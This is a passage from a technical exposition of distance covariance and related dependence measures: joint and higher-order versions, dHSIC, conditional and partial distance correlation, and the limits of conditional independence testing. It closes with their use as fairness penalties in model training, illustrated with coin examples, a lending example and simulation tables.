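If two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, the variance of their sample Pearson correlation is about 9.5 times what it would be for independent observations. A permutation test using that correlation at the 5 per cent level would wrongly reject independence about 53 per cent of the time in long series. Permutation tests using distance correlation have the same problem, which also arises when one person contributes several records. If a data set contains many claims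 by each driver, an analyst should shuffle the protected attribute between drivers, not between claims.

Shuffling a single time series is still a valid way to test whether its values are independent of each other, because if they are, every order is equally likely. Zhou introduced a distance correlation between a series and its own past values in 2012, and *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2026) develops a kernel counterpart.

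*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) compared distance covariance with HSIC using a Gaussian kernel on weakly dependent time series. It simulated series from a rule that changed when past values crossed a threshold, and tested for dependence between values one, two, four or six steps apart. At two steps, the tests became more powerful as the series length increased from 100 to 1,000 observations, and HSIC detected the dependence more often than distance covariance did.

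## Measuring dependence among three or more variables

The tests described so far compare two variables, either of which may be a vector. With three or more variables, "independent" can mean different things. Let Y be a prediction about a person, and S₁ and S₂ be two of that person's attributes.

- Under pairwise independence, no single variable tells anything about any other single variable.
- Y is independent of the vector (S₁, S₂) when Y has the same distribution for every combination of S₁ and S₂.
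- Under mutual independence, the joint distribution of all three variables is the product of their separate distributions.

Mutual independence implies the other two properties, but pairwise independence implies neither of the others. For example, let S₁ and S₂ be the results of two fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y = 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The four equally likely outcomes for (S₁, S₂, Y) are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Any two of the variables take each of their four combinations with probability 1/4, so every pair is independent, even though any two variables determine the third.

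Y can also be independent of the vector without mutual independence, because mutual independence requires the attributes in the vector to be independent of each other as well. If a model assigns scores at random, the scores are independent of age and migration background together, even if those two attributes are related. Demographic parity for several attributes, as Lee and colleagues define it, requires only that Y be independent of the vector.

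### Higher-order distance covariance

Extending dCov² directly to three single variables gives an infinite value whenever two of them are dependent. The direct extension integrates the squared gap between the joint characteristic function and the product of the three separate ones, with the weight 1/(t² s² u²). As u approaches zero, the factor e^{iuX₃} approaches 1, and the gap approaches the corresponding gap for X₁ and X₂ alone. If that gap is not zero, dividing its square by u² makes the integral infinite.

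Chakraborty and Zhang (2017), in *Distance Metrics for Measuring Joint Dependence with Application to Causal Inference*, avoided this by subtracting the average from each wave before multiplying the waves together. Their distance covariance of order k is

dCov²(X₁, …, X_k) = ∫ |E[(exp(i t₁·X₁) − f₁(t₁)) ⋯ (exp(i t_k·X_k) − f_k(t_k))]|² w(t₁) ⋯ w(t_k) dt₁ ⋯ dt_k,

where f_j is the characteristic function of X_j and w is the usual weight, 1/(c_p |t|^(1+p)) for a variable with p components. Each factor now shrinks to zero along with its own frequency. For three variables, finite averages of |X_j|² are enough to make the integral finite. With k = 2 the formula gives the ordinary dCov².

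As with two variables, the integral equals an average of products of centred distances:

dCov²(X₁, …, X_k) = E[U₁(X₁, X₁′) ⋯ U_k(X_k, X_k′)], with U_j = −Δ_j.

Here Δ_j is the centred distance for X_j. The minus sign arises because the integral that links waves to distances contains 1 − cos(t·x), so a larger distance goes with a smaller cosine. The ordinary formula can omit the minus signs because they cancel with two variables, but they do not cancel with three.

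For a fair coin, U is 1/2 when two draws agree and −1/2 when they differ. Two draws of (S₁, S₂, Y) either agree on all three variables or differ on exactly two. The product of the three U values is therefore always 1/8, so the third-order dCov² is also 1/8. Plain centred distances would give −1/8, which is impossible for an integral of squares.

For yes-or-no variables there is a simpler formula. If X_j equals 1 with probability p_j, then U_j = 2(X_j − p_j)(X_j′ − p_j), so

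dCov²(X₁, …, X_k) = 2^k × (E[(X₁ − p₁) ⋯ (X_k − p_k)])².

This extends the earlier result that dCov² = 4 Cov(X, Y)² for two such variables. The third-order term can be zero even under strong dependence. For example, if S₁, S₂ and Y all record the same fair coin flip, the term is 8 × (E[(S₁ − 1/2)³])² = 0. It is also zero whenever one variable is independent of the other two jointly, however strongly those two depend on each other.

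### Joint distance covariance

To measure every kind of dependence, Chakraborty and Zhang added up the terms of all orders. For three variables, their joint distance covariance is

JdCov = c [dCov²(X₁, X₂) + dCov²(X₁, X₃) + dCov²(X₂, X₃)] + dCov²(X₁, X₂, X₃),

where c is a positive constant that the analyst chooses. (They write JdCov² for this sum.) With d variables, each group of k variables has the weight c^(d−k). A large c puts most of the weight on pairs, and a c near zero puts it on the highest order.

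Ten variables have 1,013 groups of two or more, but there is no need to compute each term separately, because

JdCov = E[(U₁ + c) ⋯ (U_d + c)] − c^d.

Multiplying out the brackets gives c^d, terms with a single U, and products of two or more U values. The terms with a single U average to zero, and the products average to the distance covariances of every order, with the right weights. In the coin example with c = 1, two draws agree on all three variables with probability 1/4, and the product is then (3/2)³ = 27/8. Otherwise it is (3/2)(1/2)² = 3/8. The average is 9/8, and subtracting c^d = 1 gives a JdCov of 1/8. Any other c gives the same value, because the pairwise terms are all zero.

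JdCov is zero exactly under mutual independence. If the variables are mutually independent, the average inside each integral splits into a product of averages that are all zero, so every term is zero. Böttcher, Keller-Ressel and Schilling (2017), in *Distance multivariance*, give a short proof of the converse, which works upwards from pairs:

1. No term can be negative and every weight is positive, so if JdCov is zero, each term must be zero.
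2. The pairwise terms are zero, so every pair is independent.
3. For any three variables, multiplying out the average inside the integral gives f₁₂₃ − f₁f₂₃ − f₂f₁₃ − f₃f₁₂ + 2f₁f₂f₃. Here f₁₂₃ is the joint characteristic function of the three, f₂₃ that of X₂ and X₃, and so on. Pairwise independence turns f₂₃ into f₂f₃, and likewise for the other pairs, leaving f₁₂₃ − f₁f₂f₃.
4. The third-order term is zero, so this difference is zero at all frequencies, and the three variables are mutually independent.
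5. The same argument then applies to groups of four, five and so on.

The proof fails if a program uses plain centred distances, because the odd-order terms then become negative. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are independent attributes, each present in half the population. A model with output Y flags everyone who has both attributes, a quarter of those with exactly one and half of those with neither. The pairwise terms are 1/64 each for S₁ and Y and for S₂ and Y, and zero for S₁ and S₂. The third-order term is 1/32, so JdCov with c = 1 is 1/16. With the wrong sign, the third-order term would cancel the pairwise terms and the result would be zero.

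The effect of the constant c also depends on the units of the data. If all three variables double in scale, the pairwise terms grow by a factor of four and the third-order term by a factor of eight, so the same c gives the pairwise terms less relative weight. To prevent this, Chakraborty and Zhang define a scale-free version, which divides each U_j by the square root of the distance variance of X_j. In the coin example, the scaled values are 1 and −1, and the scale-free JdCov is 1.

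### One variable against all the others

The ordinary dCov² between Y and the vector (S₁, S₂) measures only whether Y depends on S₁ and S₂ together. In the coin example, two draws of the vector can differ in three ways.

| Coins that differ | Probability | Distance between the vectors | Centred distance in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 |
| One | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/4 | √2 | −1/2 |

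Only one of the two distances needs centring, so

dCov²(Y, (S₁, S₂)) = 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 − 1/4 × √2 × 1/2 = (2 − √2)/8,

or about 0.073. The corresponding distance correlation is 0.53. With the Manhattan distance, √2 becomes 2 and the result is zero, as in the earlier example of sex and migration background, which has the same structure.

A third option is to treat each combination of S₁ and S₂ as a separate category, with a distance of 1 between any two categories. In the coin example this gives 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

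The next table compares the measures in four situations, using the Euclidean distance and c = 1.

| | Sum of pairwise terms | Third-order term | JdCov | dCov² between Y and (S₁, S₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = 1 when S₁ and S₂ differ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| S₂ = S₁, and Y is a separate coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All three are the same coin | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.354 |

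When S₂ = S₁ and Y is a separate coin flip, JdCov is positive even though Y is independent of both attributes. A fairness penalty based on JdCov therefore includes dependence between the attributes, which no change to the predictions can remove. Partly for this reason, Lee and colleagues also propose CCdCov, the distance covariance between the prediction and a vector of all the attributes.

### Estimating JdCov and testing mutual independence

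The simplest estimator again treats the sample as the whole population. For each variable, compute the double-centred distance matrix and reverse its sign. Write Û_j(k, l) for the resulting entry for observations k and l. Then

estimate = (1/n²) Σ (Û₁(k, l) + c) ⋯ (Û_d(k, l) + c) − c^d,

where the sum runs over all n² pairs of observations. The computing time still grows with n², and only in proportion to the number of variables.

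Like V, the estimate is never negative, and it is too high on average when the variables are independent. A formula by Böttcher and colleagues gives the bias of each term. For 50 tosses of three independent fair coins with c = 1, the three pairwise terms add up to 0.0147 on average, and the third-order term averages 0.0024.

Chakraborty and Zhang's bias-corrected version uses U-centred matrices, again with the sign reversed:

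estimate = 1/(n(n − 3)) Σ (Ũ₁(k, l) + c) ⋯ (Ũ_d(k, l) + c) − n c^d/(n − 3).

The pairwise terms are then unbiased whether or not the variables are independent. The higher-order terms have mean zero when the variables are mutually independent, but Chakraborty and Zhang did not determine how biased these terms are when the variables are dependent.

A permutation test of mutual independence works like the one for two variables, except that it has to break every link between the variables. It keeps one variable in place and shuffles each of the others into its own random order. Shuffling S₁ and S₂ together, so that each person's pair of attributes stays intact, instead tests whether Y is independent of the vector (S₁, S₂). An analyst who shuffles them separately may reject the null hypothesis only because the two attributes are related.

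Chakraborty and Zhang used a bootstrap instead of permutation, building each artificial data set by drawing every variable's values separately, with replacement, from the observed ones. They proved that the test's false-positive rate is correct in large samples, but it can be too low in small samples with heavy tails. With 50 observations of five independent variables, each the cube of a normal variable, the test rejected independence 2.2 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, compared with 4.7 per cent for the scale-free version.

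### Other constructions

Böttcher and colleagues developed nearly the same measures under other names. Their distance multivariance is the square root of the highest-order term, and the square of their total distance multivariance is JdCov with c = 1. For the coin example, which they attribute to Bernstein, they obtain 1/(2√2), the square root of 1/8. Their theory allows many other distances, including Minkowski distances with an exponent above 1 and up to 2, but not the Manhattan distance, which has an exponent of 1.

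They also proved that if the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, the highest-order term is the product of the two groups' terms. This makes individual terms harder to interpret. For example, if X₁ and X₂ both record one coin toss, and X₃ and X₄ both record another, the fourth-order term is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, although no dependence links all four variables. Chakraborty and Zhang define a "distance cumulant" that subtracts such products and is zero in this case, but the computation it requires grows steeply with the number of variables.

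*Generalizing Distance Covariance to Measure and Test Multivariate Mutual Dependence* (Jin and Matteson, 2017) proposes three other measures that are zero exactly when the variables are mutually independent. The "complete" measure is the energy distance between the variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were mutually independent, and it is about 0.061 for the coins. Calculating it directly takes about n^(2d) steps, which is a trillion for 100 observations of three variables. A shortcut creates artificial independent observations by combining X₁ from one observation with X₂ from the next and X₃ from the one after. This takes only about n² steps, but it doubles the statistic's limiting distribution under independence, so a dependence must be stronger to be detected.

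The other two measures add up ordinary distance covariances. The asymmetric one compares each variable with all those after it in a list:

dCov²(X₁, (X₂, X₃)) + dCov²(X₂, X₃).

If both terms are zero, X₁ is independent of the other two variables and those two are independent of each other, so all three are mutually independent. The asymmetric sum can depend on the order in which the variables are listed. The symmetric measure avoids this by comparing each variable with all the others. For the coins, the asymmetric sum is 0.073 and the symmetric measure is three times as large, at about 0.220.

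When there are very many variables, some researchers test only pairs. *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance* (Yao, Zhang and Shao, 2016) builds a test from the distance covariances of all pairs of variables. Under mutual independence, the test statistic approaches a standard normal distribution, so the test needs no shuffling. The theory places little restriction on how fast the number of variables grows with the sample size. But in the coin example, every pairwise distance covariance is zero in the population, so more data would not help the test detect the dependence. For jointly normal variables, testing pairs is enough because pairwise independence implies mutual independence.

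The kernel counterpart is dHSIC, which Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence*, introduced together with permutation, bootstrap and gamma-approximation tests. With a kernel k_j for each variable,

dHSIC = E[∏ k_j(X_j, X_j′)] + ∏ E[k_j(X_j, X_j′)] − 2 E[∏ m_j(X_j)],

where ∏ denotes a product over all the variables and m_j(x) is the average similarity of x to a random draw of X_j. It is a squared kernel distance between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones. *Differentially Private Joint Independence Test* (2025) expresses the same distance as the largest difference that any function from a certain bounded class can have between its averages under the two distributions.

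For the coins, let the kernel be 1 when two values agree and g when they differ. Then dHSIC is (1 − g)³/8. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 has g = 0.61, which gives a dHSIC of about 0.008. dHSIC is positive for every bandwidth, but it is very small when the bandwidth is large because g is then close to 1.

Böttcher and colleagues' calculations also relate JdCov to dHSIC. If the kernel for X_j is U_j + c, every average similarity equals c and the dHSIC formula reduces to JdCov. The match is only formal, because this kernel depends on the distribution of X_j and can be unbounded, whereas Pfister and colleagues' theory uses fixed, bounded kernels. In numerical experiments with the fixed distance kernel, the two measures were strongly associated but not identical.

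### How much power the tests have

Chakraborty and Zhang compared several tests on 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. In the first setting, X and Y are independent normal variables, while Z has a random size and takes the sign of XY. Every pair is independent, but the three variables are not mutually independent, because the product XYZ is never negative. The second setting has ten jointly normal variables in a row, with a correlation of 0.25 between neighbours and weaker correlations between variables further apart. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each test rejected mutual independence at the 5 per cent level, with 50 observations per data set.

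| Test | Three variables, sign pattern | Ten normal variables |
|---|---|---|
| JdCov, c = 0.5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| JdCov, c = 1 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| JdCov, c = 2 | 56.7 | 58.0 |
| dHSIC | 79.4 | 7.0 |
| Asymmetric sum | 10.6 | 54.5 |

A small c works best for the sign pattern, which has only third-order dependence. It works worst for the normal variables, because nearly all the information about their dependence is in the pairwise terms. If every pair has the same weak correlation ρ, the pairwise terms are roughly proportional to ρ², while the third- and fourth-order terms shrink at least as fast as ρ⁴.

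An analyst who tries several values of c and reports the smallest p-value will reject independence too often. Chakraborty and Zhang suggest first testing whether the data are jointly normal, then setting c above 1 if the test does not reject normality and below 1 if it does. With this rule, the power was 96.2 per cent for the sign pattern and 51.7 per cent for the ten normal variables. In the coin example, all the tests in the table rejected independence in every data set of 50 observations.

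Irrelevant components can make higher-order dependence hard to detect. In another simulation, X, Y and Z were vectors of ten components, and the sign pattern linked only their first components. With 100 observations and c = 1, JdCov rejected independence in 2.7 per cent of data sets, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The scale-free version rejected it in 14.7 per cent.

Chakraborty and Zhang also used the tests to choose between causal models. Such a model predicts each variable from its supposed causes, and if the model is correct, the remaining errors should be mutually independent. They simulated 392 observations of age, blood glucose and blood pressure, using relations fitted to real health data. From 27 candidate models, they selected the one with the largest p-value. Over 100 repetitions, the scale-free JdCov found the correct model 61 times, dHSIC 52 times, ordinary JdCov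 45 times and the asymmetric sum 32 times. With so few repetitions, the gap between 45 and 52 could be chance. They had to refit the model to every bootstrap sample because estimated errors do not behave exactly like the true ones. Without refitting, the model that each test chose most often was far from the correct one.

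## Measuring dependence given a third variable

Equalised odds requires a prediction to be independent of the protected attribute only among people with the same true outcome, so a prediction that satisfies it can still depend on the attribute across the whole population. For example, a bank's model might flag 75 per cent of the borrowers who later default and 25 per cent of those who repay, in every group.

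| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Defaulted | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged | 55 | 35 |
| Flagged, among those who defaulted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Flagged, among those who repaid | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The dCov² between flag and group is 0.01 overall, because group 1 contains more defaulters, but it is zero within each outcome. A penalty on the ordinary dCov² would push the model away from predictions that already satisfy equalised odds.

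Two variables can also be independent overall but dependent given a third. Suppose the first coin in the earlier example is the attribute, the second is the prediction, and the outcome is 1 when they differ. The prediction is independent of the attribute overall, so the model satisfies demographic parity. But the two always match among people with outcome 0 and always differ among people with outcome 1, so the model violates equalised odds completely.

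### Conditional distance covariance

Let X be the prediction, Y the protected attribute and Z the true outcome. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, at every value z, they are independent among people with Z = z. Poczos and Schneider (2012), in *Conditional Distance Variance and Correlation*, extended distance correlation to this setting by weighting the products of distances. The version that fairness researchers use comes from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Distance Correlation*. It replaces each characteristic function in dCov² with the characteristic function among people with Z = z:

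dCov²(X, Y | z) = 1/(c_p c_q) ∫∫ |f_{X,Y|z}(t, s) − f_{X|z}(t) f_{Y|z}(s)|² / (|t|^(1+p) |s|^(1+q)) dt ds.

This is the ordinary dCov² of a subpopulation, so it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent within that subpopulation, provided both have finite means at that z. In the coin example, it is 1/4 at both values of z.

To get a single number, one averages over Z:

S = E[a(Z) dCov²(X, Y | Z)],

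where a is a function that is positive wherever Z can occur. No part of the average is negative, so S is zero only under conditional independence. Wang and colleagues used a(z) = 12 f(z)⁴, where f is the density of Z. Chakraborty and Shojaie (2022), in *Nonparametric Causal Structure Learning in High Dimensions*, took the plain average, with a(z) = 1.

If Z is continuous, hardly any two observations share the same value, so the estimator also uses observations with nearby values. Around each z, observation k receives the weight

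w_k = K(Z_k − z) / Σ_j K(Z_j − z), with K(u) = exp(−|u|²/(2h²)).

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall. An observation one bandwidth away from z counts 61 per cent as much as one at z, and an observation three bandwidths away counts 1 per cent as much. The weights then replace the equal weights in the formula for plain distances:

D(z) = Σ w_k w_l a_kl b_kl + (Σ w_k w_l a_kl)(Σ w_k w_l b_kl) − 2 Σ w_k w_l w_m a_kl b_km.

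D(z) is the dCov² of a population in which observation k has probability w_k, so it cannot be negative. The last step averages a(Z_i) D(Z_i) over all observations.

The factor 12 f(z)⁴ simplifies the computation. D(z) also equals a sum over groups of four observations, divided by 12. Each group's term is multiplied by four weights, whose denominators multiply to (ΣK)⁴. Since ΣK/n estimates the density f(z) up to a constant, the factor cancels both divisors, and the program never divides by a tiny number where data are sparse.

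The calculation still takes about n³ steps, because it repeats a sum over n² pairs for each of n values of z. *A Distribution Free Conditional Independence Test with Applications to Causal Discovery* (2021) lists this heavy computation as a drawback of the method. The long running time matters less in small training batches. On CelebA, Huang and Liu's training took 54 minutes 59 seconds with the conditional penalty, about nine minutes longer than with the ordinary one.

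### Class labels and their weights

If Z is a class label, such as "defaulted" or "repaid", no smoothing is necessary. S becomes a weighted sum of within-class distance covariances:

S = π₁ dCov²(X, Y | Z = 1) + … + π_K dCov²(X, Y | Z = K).

S is zero only under conditional independence, whatever positive weights are used. When some dependence remains, the weights determine how much each class contributes to S. An average over people gives each class a weight equal to its share of the population. The extra factor f⁴ in Wang and colleagues' version changes this weight to the fifth power of the share. Shi and colleagues average over all groups of four people from the same class, which makes the weights roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share.

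Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers default and the two groups are equally large within each outcome. The model flags 90 per cent of defaulters in one group and 30 per cent in the other, but its flag rates among those who repaid differ by two percentage points. The within-class value of dCov² is 0.09 for defaulters and 0.0001 for those who repaid. The table rescales each set of weights to add up to 1.

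| Weights | Weight on defaulters | S |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.045 |
| Class share | 10% | 0.009 |
| Fourth power of share | 0.015% | 0.00011 |
| Fifth power of share | 0.0017% | 0.00010 |

With the last two weightings, S would hardly change if the model treated the two groups of defaulters identically. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their weights give rare classes little protection, and say the choice of weights should depend on which classes the user wants to protect.

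Equal weights have a drawback too, because an estimate from a few people counts as much as one from many. The bias-corrected estimator needs at least four people in a class. If a class makes up 10 per cent of the data, about 60 per cent of random batches of 32 contain fewer than four of its members. The uncorrected estimator V can be computed with fewer, but its upward bias roughly doubles each time the class size halves.

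Huang and Liu apply the kernel estimator even to class labels. They set the bandwidth by Silverman's rule,

h = (n(r + 2)/4)^(−1/(r+4)),

where r is the number of components of Z. With labels coded 0 and 1 and a batch of 64, h is 0.46, so a person from the other class still counts about 10 per cent as much as one from the same class. In the opening example, this mixing would give a dCov² of about 0.002 among defaulters instead of zero. With a batch of 1,024, the other class's relative weight falls below 0.1 per cent. Computing each class separately avoids the problem at any batch size.

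### Continuous outcomes and the bandwidth

For a continuous outcome, such as the cost of an insurance claim, the estimator has to mix people with different outcomes. Let Z be standard normal, and let X and Y each equal Z plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. For 1,000 observations, Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of h = 0.27. Within the weighted sample around any z, the remaining variation in Z gives X and Y a Pearson correlation of 0.06. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, this correlation is 0.42. The bandwidth therefore has to be narrower when X and Y are more closely related to Z.

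A narrower bandwidth reduces the effective number of observations at each point. With h = 0.27, the weights around z = 0 are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted observations, and those around z = 2 to about 60. If Z has five independent standard normal components, the rule gives a wider bandwidth of 0.44, but the weights at the centre are equivalent to only about 47 observations.

Smoothing over Z adds a term C h² to Huang and Liu's error bound for the conditional estimator, where h is the bandwidth and C is an unspecified constant. The bound also assumes that Z has a smooth density, which is false when Z is a class label. The R function described on RDocumentation sets its default bandwidths using rules for estimating the density of Z. These rules don't use X or Y, so the bandwidths cannot adapt to how closely X and Y follow Z.

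Testing also needs a different kind of resampling, because shuffling Y across the whole sample would break its link with Z as well as with X. For each observation, the local bootstrap instead draws a new X and a new Y separately from observations with similar Z. The R function makes 99 such samples by default, so its p-value cannot usefully go below 0.01. Chakraborty and Shojaie used a local bootstrap to decide which variables in a causal network have a direct link. Their method did nearly as well as one based on partial correlations when the data were normally distributed, and better when they were not.

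### Partial distance correlation

Ordinary partial correlation regresses X and Y linearly on Z and correlates the residuals. For jointly normal variables, it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Székely and Rizzo looked for a distance-based counterpart that would need neither a bandwidth nor a division into classes.

They treated each U-centred distance matrix as a vector. The inner product of two such matrices, written ⟨Ã, B̃⟩, is the bias-corrected estimator U. Let Ã, B̃ and G̃ be the matrices for X, Y and Z. Removing from Ã the part that points in the direction of G̃ leaves

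P_X = Ã − (⟨Ã, G̃⟩ / ⟨G̃, G̃⟩) G̃,

and P_Y follows in the same way from B̃. The partial distance covariance is ⟨P_X, P_Y⟩. The partial distance correlation, pdCor, is the cosine of the angle between P_X and P_Y, so it lies between −1 and 1.

U-centring is essential here because subtracting one double-centred matrix from another usually gives a matrix that no set of points could have produced. Székely and Rizzo proved that, with U-centring, every matrix formed by such subtractions is the U-centred distance matrix of some n points in at most n − 2 dimensions. Their proof uses the fact that adding a constant to all off-diagonal distances leaves the U-centred matrix unchanged. Because these points exist, a program can reconstruct them for P_X and P_Y and apply the usual permutation test.

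In the population, the definition reduces to a formula with the same form as ordinary partial correlation:

pdCor = [dCor²(X, Y) − dCor²(X, Z) dCor²(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − dCor⁴(X, Z))(1 − dCor⁴(Y, Z))].

In the opening example, dCor² is 0.040 between flag and group, 0.242 between flag and outcome, and 0.167 between group and outcome. The product of the last two is also 0.040, so pdCor between flag and group given outcome is zero, as hoped.

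But a pdCor of zero is not equivalent to conditional independence, as Székely and Rizzo point out. In the coin example, all three pairwise distance correlations are zero. Since pdCor is computed only from these, it is also zero, even though the attribute determines the prediction once the outcome is known.

Székely and Rizzo use normal variables to show that pdCor can be nonzero when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and zero when they are conditionally dependent. In the first example, X and Y are each the sum of Z and separate noise, as above with a noise standard deviation of 1, and pdCor is 0.024. In the second, the Pearson correlation is 0.224 between X and Y and 0.493 between each of them and Z. Then pdCor is exactly zero, but the ordinary partial correlation is −0.025, so X and Y are conditionally dependent.

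In the first example, a test of whether pdCor is zero will reject with enough data, even though X and Y are conditionally independent. Slipetz, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying nonlinear relations among random variables*, warn of such false positives. They attribute them to non-normal variables, but the variables in Székely and Rizzo's example are normal. pdCor is therefore a quick descriptive measure but a poor basis for certifying equalised odds.

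### Why conditional independence is hard to test

No statistic can fully remove this difficulty. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved a no-free-lunch theorem for continuous Z. If a test wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then its power is at most 5 per cent against every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally dependent, at any sample size. This holds even if the variables are restricted to a bounded range.

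The idea of the proof is to hide X inside Z. Cut Z off after eight decimal places and write the digits of X behind them, so that Z = 0.41726358 and X = 0.83 become Z = 0.4172635883. The new Z is almost the same number as before, but it determines X. Once it is known, Y can add no information about X, so X and Y are conditionally independent given the new Z. A test that often rejects on the original data will also reject on the nearly identical altered data, where rejection is a false positive. (The full proof adds a little noise and chooses among many ways of hiding X, to deal with tests that react to tiny changes in the data.)

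Ordinary independence does not have this problem, because a permutation test controls false positives for every distribution. The theorem also does not apply when Z takes only a few values, since an analyst can test independence within each level and combine the results. Equalised odds is therefore testable for a yes-or-no outcome, but not for a continuous one, even if the prediction and the attribute are both yes-or-no variables. Sorting a continuous outcome into bands restores a valid test, but it tests independence given the band rather than given the exact outcome. If one group has higher claim costs within a band, accurate predictions will differ between the groups there.

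Any useful test with continuous Z must therefore rely on assumptions. One option is to assume that the distribution of X given Z is known. Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure requires less. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and tests whether the mean of these products is zero. Under conditional independence, the standardised average is approximately normal if both regressions are accurate enough. Under mild further conditions, it is enough for each regression's mean squared error to shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

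Slipetz and colleagues adapted this approach by applying distance correlation to the prediction errors, after also removing any linear relation between them. In their simulations, the test rarely rejected when there was no nonlinear relation. But testing prediction errors for independence can go wrong, as in an example from Shah and Peters. Let X and Y each equal Z times independent normal noise. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and the best prediction of each is zero, so the errors are X and Y. Both tend to be large in magnitude when Z is far from zero, so they are dependent, and a distance correlation test would wrongly reject conditional independence.

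The generalised covariance measure avoids this error because the products still average zero. However, it is less sensitive, because it detects only a covariance that remains after averaging over Z. In the coin example, the covariance between attribute and prediction is 1/4 at one outcome and −1/4 at the other, so the average is zero and the test has no power. Shah and Peters allow the analyst to transform X and Y using Z before testing, and reversing the sign of X at one outcome would reveal the dependence. The analyst has to choose such transformations without looking at the data.

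## Using distance covariance as a penalty in training

Training uses a dCov² penalty in the same way for any fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the penalty measures the dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, and for equalised odds it uses conditional distance covariance. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of n people, with their features, true outcomes and protected attributes.
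2. Compute a prediction ŷ_k for each person from the features.
3. Compute the distances a_kl = |ŷ_k − ŷ_l| between predictions, and the double-centred distance matrix B of the attributes.
4. Compute V = (1/n²) Σ a_kl B_kl, multiply it by λ and add the result to the prediction loss. (Centring one of the two matrices is enough.)
5. Update the model's parameters by one step of gradient descent on this total.

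### The gradient

The matrix B does not depend on the model, so only the distances between predictions change during training. When ŷ_k rises slightly, its distance to every lower prediction grows and its distance to every higher one shrinks. The derivative of V is therefore

∂V/∂ŷ_k = (2/n²) Σ_l sign(ŷ_k − ŷ_l) B_kl,

where the sign is 1 or −1. If each prediction is a vector, the unit vector pointing from ŷ_l to ŷ_k replaces the sign. Software then multiplies each derivative by the effect of a parameter on ŷ_k and adds up the results over the batch.

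In this example, a batch has four people in two equal groups. The entries of B are −1/2 for two people in the same group and 1/2 for two people in different groups. The last column shows the predictions after a step of 0.4 times the gradient, which is applied directly to the predictions and leaves out the prediction loss.

| Person | Group | Prediction | Derivative of V | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
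| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.0625 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1875 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1875 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.775 |

V falls from 0.075 to 0.044. The step pulls together the predictions for people in different groups and pushes apart those for people in the same group, which is why the predictions for persons 2 and 3 move furthest. For single-number predictions, the derivative depends only on their order, not on how far apart they are. In a large batch, the pull still weakens as the two groups' predictions overlap more, because more of the positive and negative terms in the derivative cancel.

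The absolute value has no derivative at zero, so software must choose a value to use when two predictions are equal. Any number between −1 and 1, called a subgradient, is a valid substitute for the sign, and software usually takes 0. Programs that compute a distance as the square root of a squared distance can produce an undefined gradient, because the square root has an infinite slope at zero. Setting a tiny positive lower limit on the squared distances prevents this.

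V is not a convex function of the predictions. In the four-person batch, the predictions (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) both give V = 0, but their midpoint (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5) gives 0.0625. Gradient descent can therefore end in different places from different starting points, as it can with neural networks in general.

The bias-corrected estimator U, computed on batches, averages to the population value, and under mild conditions its gradient averages to the population gradient. But distance correlation is a ratio, so the average of its batch values generally differs from the population value. *B2P-Corr* (2026) addresses this gap for correlation losses in general by carrying compact summaries of the data from batch to batch. It reports a smaller gap and more stable training with negligible overhead.

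### Fixing λ or raising it during training

The simplest way to set λ is to train several models, each with a different fixed value, and compare them. Lee and colleagues do this, comparing the models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each group's distribution of predictions lies from the pooled distribution. The decision-maker can then check the models without relying on the penalty itself.

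Huang and Liu instead change λ during training. They start from the constraint that the penalty must be zero and treat λ as its dual variable, a price that rises for as long as the model violates the constraint. After each pass through the data, they set

new λ = old λ + β × average penalty over the batches,

where β is a step size. They offer this as an alternative for cases where a specific λ is hard to choose.

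The rule only partly removes the need to choose λ. V is never negative, so λ can never fall. V also averages above zero even when predictions and attribute are independent, so λ keeps rising until training stops. Its final value depends on its starting value, β and the number of passes. Huang and Liu drew their trade-off curves between accuracy and fairness by starting λ at different values between 0.5 and 20.

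A standard variant allows a tolerance ε. It adds β × (penalty − ε) to λ, so λ falls again once the penalty is below ε, though never below zero. The developer then has to choose ε, but this at least means deciding how much dependence is acceptable.

### Lowering the penalty by shrinking the scores

Multiplying all predictions by a number c between 0 and 1 multiplies dCov² by c. Shrinking them towards a fixed value such as 0.5 by the same factor has the same effect, because dCov² depends on the predictions only through the distances between them. A classifier can therefore lower its penalty by giving less confident scores, without changing any decision made with a threshold of 0.5.

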